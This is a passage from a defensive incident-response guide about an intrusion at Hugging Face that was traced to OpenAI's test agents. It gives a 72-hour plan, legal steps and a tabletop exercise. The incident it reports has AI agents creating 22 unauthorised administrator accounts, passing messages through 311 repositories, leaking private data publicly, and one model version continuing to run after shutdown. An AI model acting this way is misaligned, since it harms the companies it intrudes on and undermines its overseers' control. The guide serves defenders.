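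Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Using such a model avoided refusals and kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. When the intruder might be a lab's model, a victim that uploads its logs to a commercial service could also be giving evidence to the company it later sues.

To be ready, a company needs the model's files, machines that can run it outside the network under attack, and staff who have tried it on logs from a past incident. Hugging Face had unusual advantages because running models is its business. A smaller company could hire an incident response firm in advance and ask which model the firm would use.

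Labs now offer defenders more access. Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is a long time in an emergency, so a company should apply now. An administrator may also have to switch on access for business accounts, and an outside firm needs separate approval to use it for clients. Anthropic warns that some refusals will continue, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data. OpenAI has a similar tier called Daybreak Blue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. These programmes should help with most incidents, but a company still needs its own model for incidents in which a lab is a suspect.

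### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their cases on July 20 through two stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. A shared credential is good evidence of a link because it is usually a long random string that would not appear in two investigations by chance. Two unrelated intruders could still have found the same leaked credential, but the link was stronger because both investigations had also found the same outside storage account and OpenAI server name.

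The companies might have made the connection three days earlier, when OpenAI got in touch about its own data. OpenAI could have recognised the server name if Hugging Face had already found it and asked about it. Companies can compare stolen credentials without sending them to each other. Each company runs the credentials it holds through the same hash function, which turns each one into a code, and if two codes match, so do the credentials. The code is practically impossible to reverse if the credential is long and random.

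Some of the best evidence was on other people's systems. In a summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it based its reconstruction on logs it recovered from the Modal customer's container while stopping the attack. OpenAI preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them from public view. Both investigations would have been much harder if the account holders had wiped everything as soon as they heard of the problem.

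OpenAI also needed more than a day to stop everything. On July 20, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it later found another version, which it stopped on July 29. A victim should therefore ask the lab for a written list of the models and test runs it has stopped, and ask again a week later.

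### The first 72 hours

This plan starts at the first credible sign of an intruder, before anyone knows whether a person or a model is responsible. It can also start with a call from a lab, which may come very late, as it did for the Philadelphia police.

| Hours | What the company does | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Pages a responder, suspends AI agents on the affected systems, copies logs and machines, and starts a record of decisions | Security |
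| 4 to 12 | Shuts out the intruder, replaces every credential and signing key it could have reached, calls the insurer and police, and lists legal deadlines | Security and legal |
| 12 to 24 | Sends labs, testers and hosts a list of server names, accounts and hashed credentials, and asks them to preserve records | Security |
| 24 to 48 | Tells customers who need to act, and compares evidence with anyone who reports a match | Customer team and security |
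| 48 to 72 | Files any remaining notices, checks whether the intruder has returned, and publishes what it knows | Legal and communications |

Some legal deadlines fall within the first day or two, so the company has to adjust the order of its response steps to meet them. If copying a machine would give the intruder time to take more data, the company should disconnect the machine before copying it.

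The company should call the lab's security team rather than an account manager, who may treat the question as a routine complaint. While the source is unknown, it should contact every lab on its exposure list and the main outside testers. It should ask whether they are running cyber evaluations, whether anything on the list appears in their records, and whether they will pause the tests while they check, and state that it has not authorised any access. A bystander without a contact can use the address a lab publishes for reporting security flaws, or ask its national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on. Labs also have trouble reaching victims, so every company should publish a security address that somebody reads at weekends.

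Once a lab confirms a match, the company should ask for the transcripts of every run that touched its systems, a list of what the agents took, and a list of everywhere they put it. The July agents moved some private data into public repositories, so copies may remain online after the company shuts out the intruder. The lab should save a secure copy as evidence before it removes the public ones. A contractual right to notice helps with these requests, but the company should make them even without one.

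Robinson (2026), who runs the publication ComplexDiscovery, points out that the fullest record of an agent's actions may be in logs that a company doesn't routinely keep or monitor. When a lawsuit is reasonably likely, US federal courts expect both sides to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. Courts reserve the most serious penalties for a party that intended to deprive its opponent of those records. Victims have this duty too, which is another reason to copy a machine before rebuilding it.

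A company should first notify customers who need to protect themselves. On July 16, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens while it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. Dubach also warns that a lack of bulk copying in the logs doesn't mean that nothing left the company. A good notice separates what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking, and gives a date for the next update.

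Companies must meet regulators' reporting deadlines even if they have not identified the intruder. Under the GDPR, a company responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours, so companies should check which limit applies. US banks have 36 hours to report serious disruptions, and companies listed in the US have four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material. A 72-hour deadline counted from July 13 would have passed on July 16, four days before Hugging Face learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

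Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI identified itself, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Reporting early makes sense because the intruder could be a criminal or a foreign government, and a victim can report an unknown intruder without accusing any lab.

### Working with a lab that may become an opponent

A victim needs the lab's records to repair its systems, but anything it tells the lab might later help the lab's legal defence. In July, OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were working for its lawyers, so the victim should involve its own lawyer from the first day.

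Engineers from the lab and the victim can exchange facts while lawyers deal with fault and payment. A one-page agreement could say that neither side admits fault or gives up a claim by sharing information, and that the victim can still talk to police, regulators, insurers and customers. It could also pause the time limit for suing (two years under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) so that the victim doesn't have to sue early to keep its claim.

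The victim should assume that the lab will eventually read its investigators' report. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a US court ordered the bank to give its outside investigators' report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. It is safer to keep the facts in one document and the lawyers' advice about fault in another, and to share only the facts with the lab.

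Help from the lab can be valuable. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave it access to a programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models more freely. Neither company has reported that Hugging Face gave up any claims in return. A victim should refuse help that requires it to drop its claims before it knows its losses. It should also consult its insurer before agreeing to drop any claims, because it could lose its cover by doing so. It should be careful about praising the lab in public, since the lab could quote the praise in court.

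### A two-hour tabletop exercise

Lowenstein Sandler recommends rehearsing an incident in which the company does not at first know that the activity came from its own systems. In this version for the invented hosting firm, early evidence points to the firm's own coding agent, but the intruders turn out to be a lab's test agents. An organiser reads out each event, and people from security, engineering, legal, communications and customer support decide what to do.

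| Minute | Time in the story | Event | Good response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 02:00 | Someone tries a decoy credential from the upload system | A responder starts work within 15 minutes | The alert waits until Monday |
| 15 | Saturday, 03:00 | Logs show the coding agent's token in use | Staff suspend the agent, cancel the token and keep looking for other sources | Nobody knows who can suspend it |
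| 35 | Saturday, 09:00 | A commercial model refuses to analyse the logs | Staff start the in-house model within an hour | Someone pastes live credentials into another chatbot |
| 55 | Sunday, 12:00 | A lab that stores data with the firm asks whether its data is safe | Security replies and asks the lab to check server names and hashed credentials | An account manager sends a standard reassurance |
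| 75 | Monday, 10:00 | A bank customer asks whether the intruder took its data | The firm says what it has confirmed and when it will write again | The firm says "no" before anyone has checked |
| 90 | Monday, 16:00 | The lab says its test agents were responsible and offers help if the firm drops all claims | The firm accepts the evidence, refuses the condition and calls its insurer | Someone signs, or the firm stops talking to the lab |
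| 105 | Tuesday, 01:00 | The lab says it has stopped every run, then a second decoy raises an alarm | Staff assume the intruder is still active and check whether they replaced the signing keys | The firm has already closed the incident |

Staff should actually suspend a test agent and start the in-house model during the exercise, because people can say "we would switch it off" without knowing how. At minute 55, the organiser should send the most senior person out of the room to see whether anyone else has the authority to decide. The firm should assign each failure to someone, with a deadline for fixing it, and repeat the exercise before it gives any lab deeper access.
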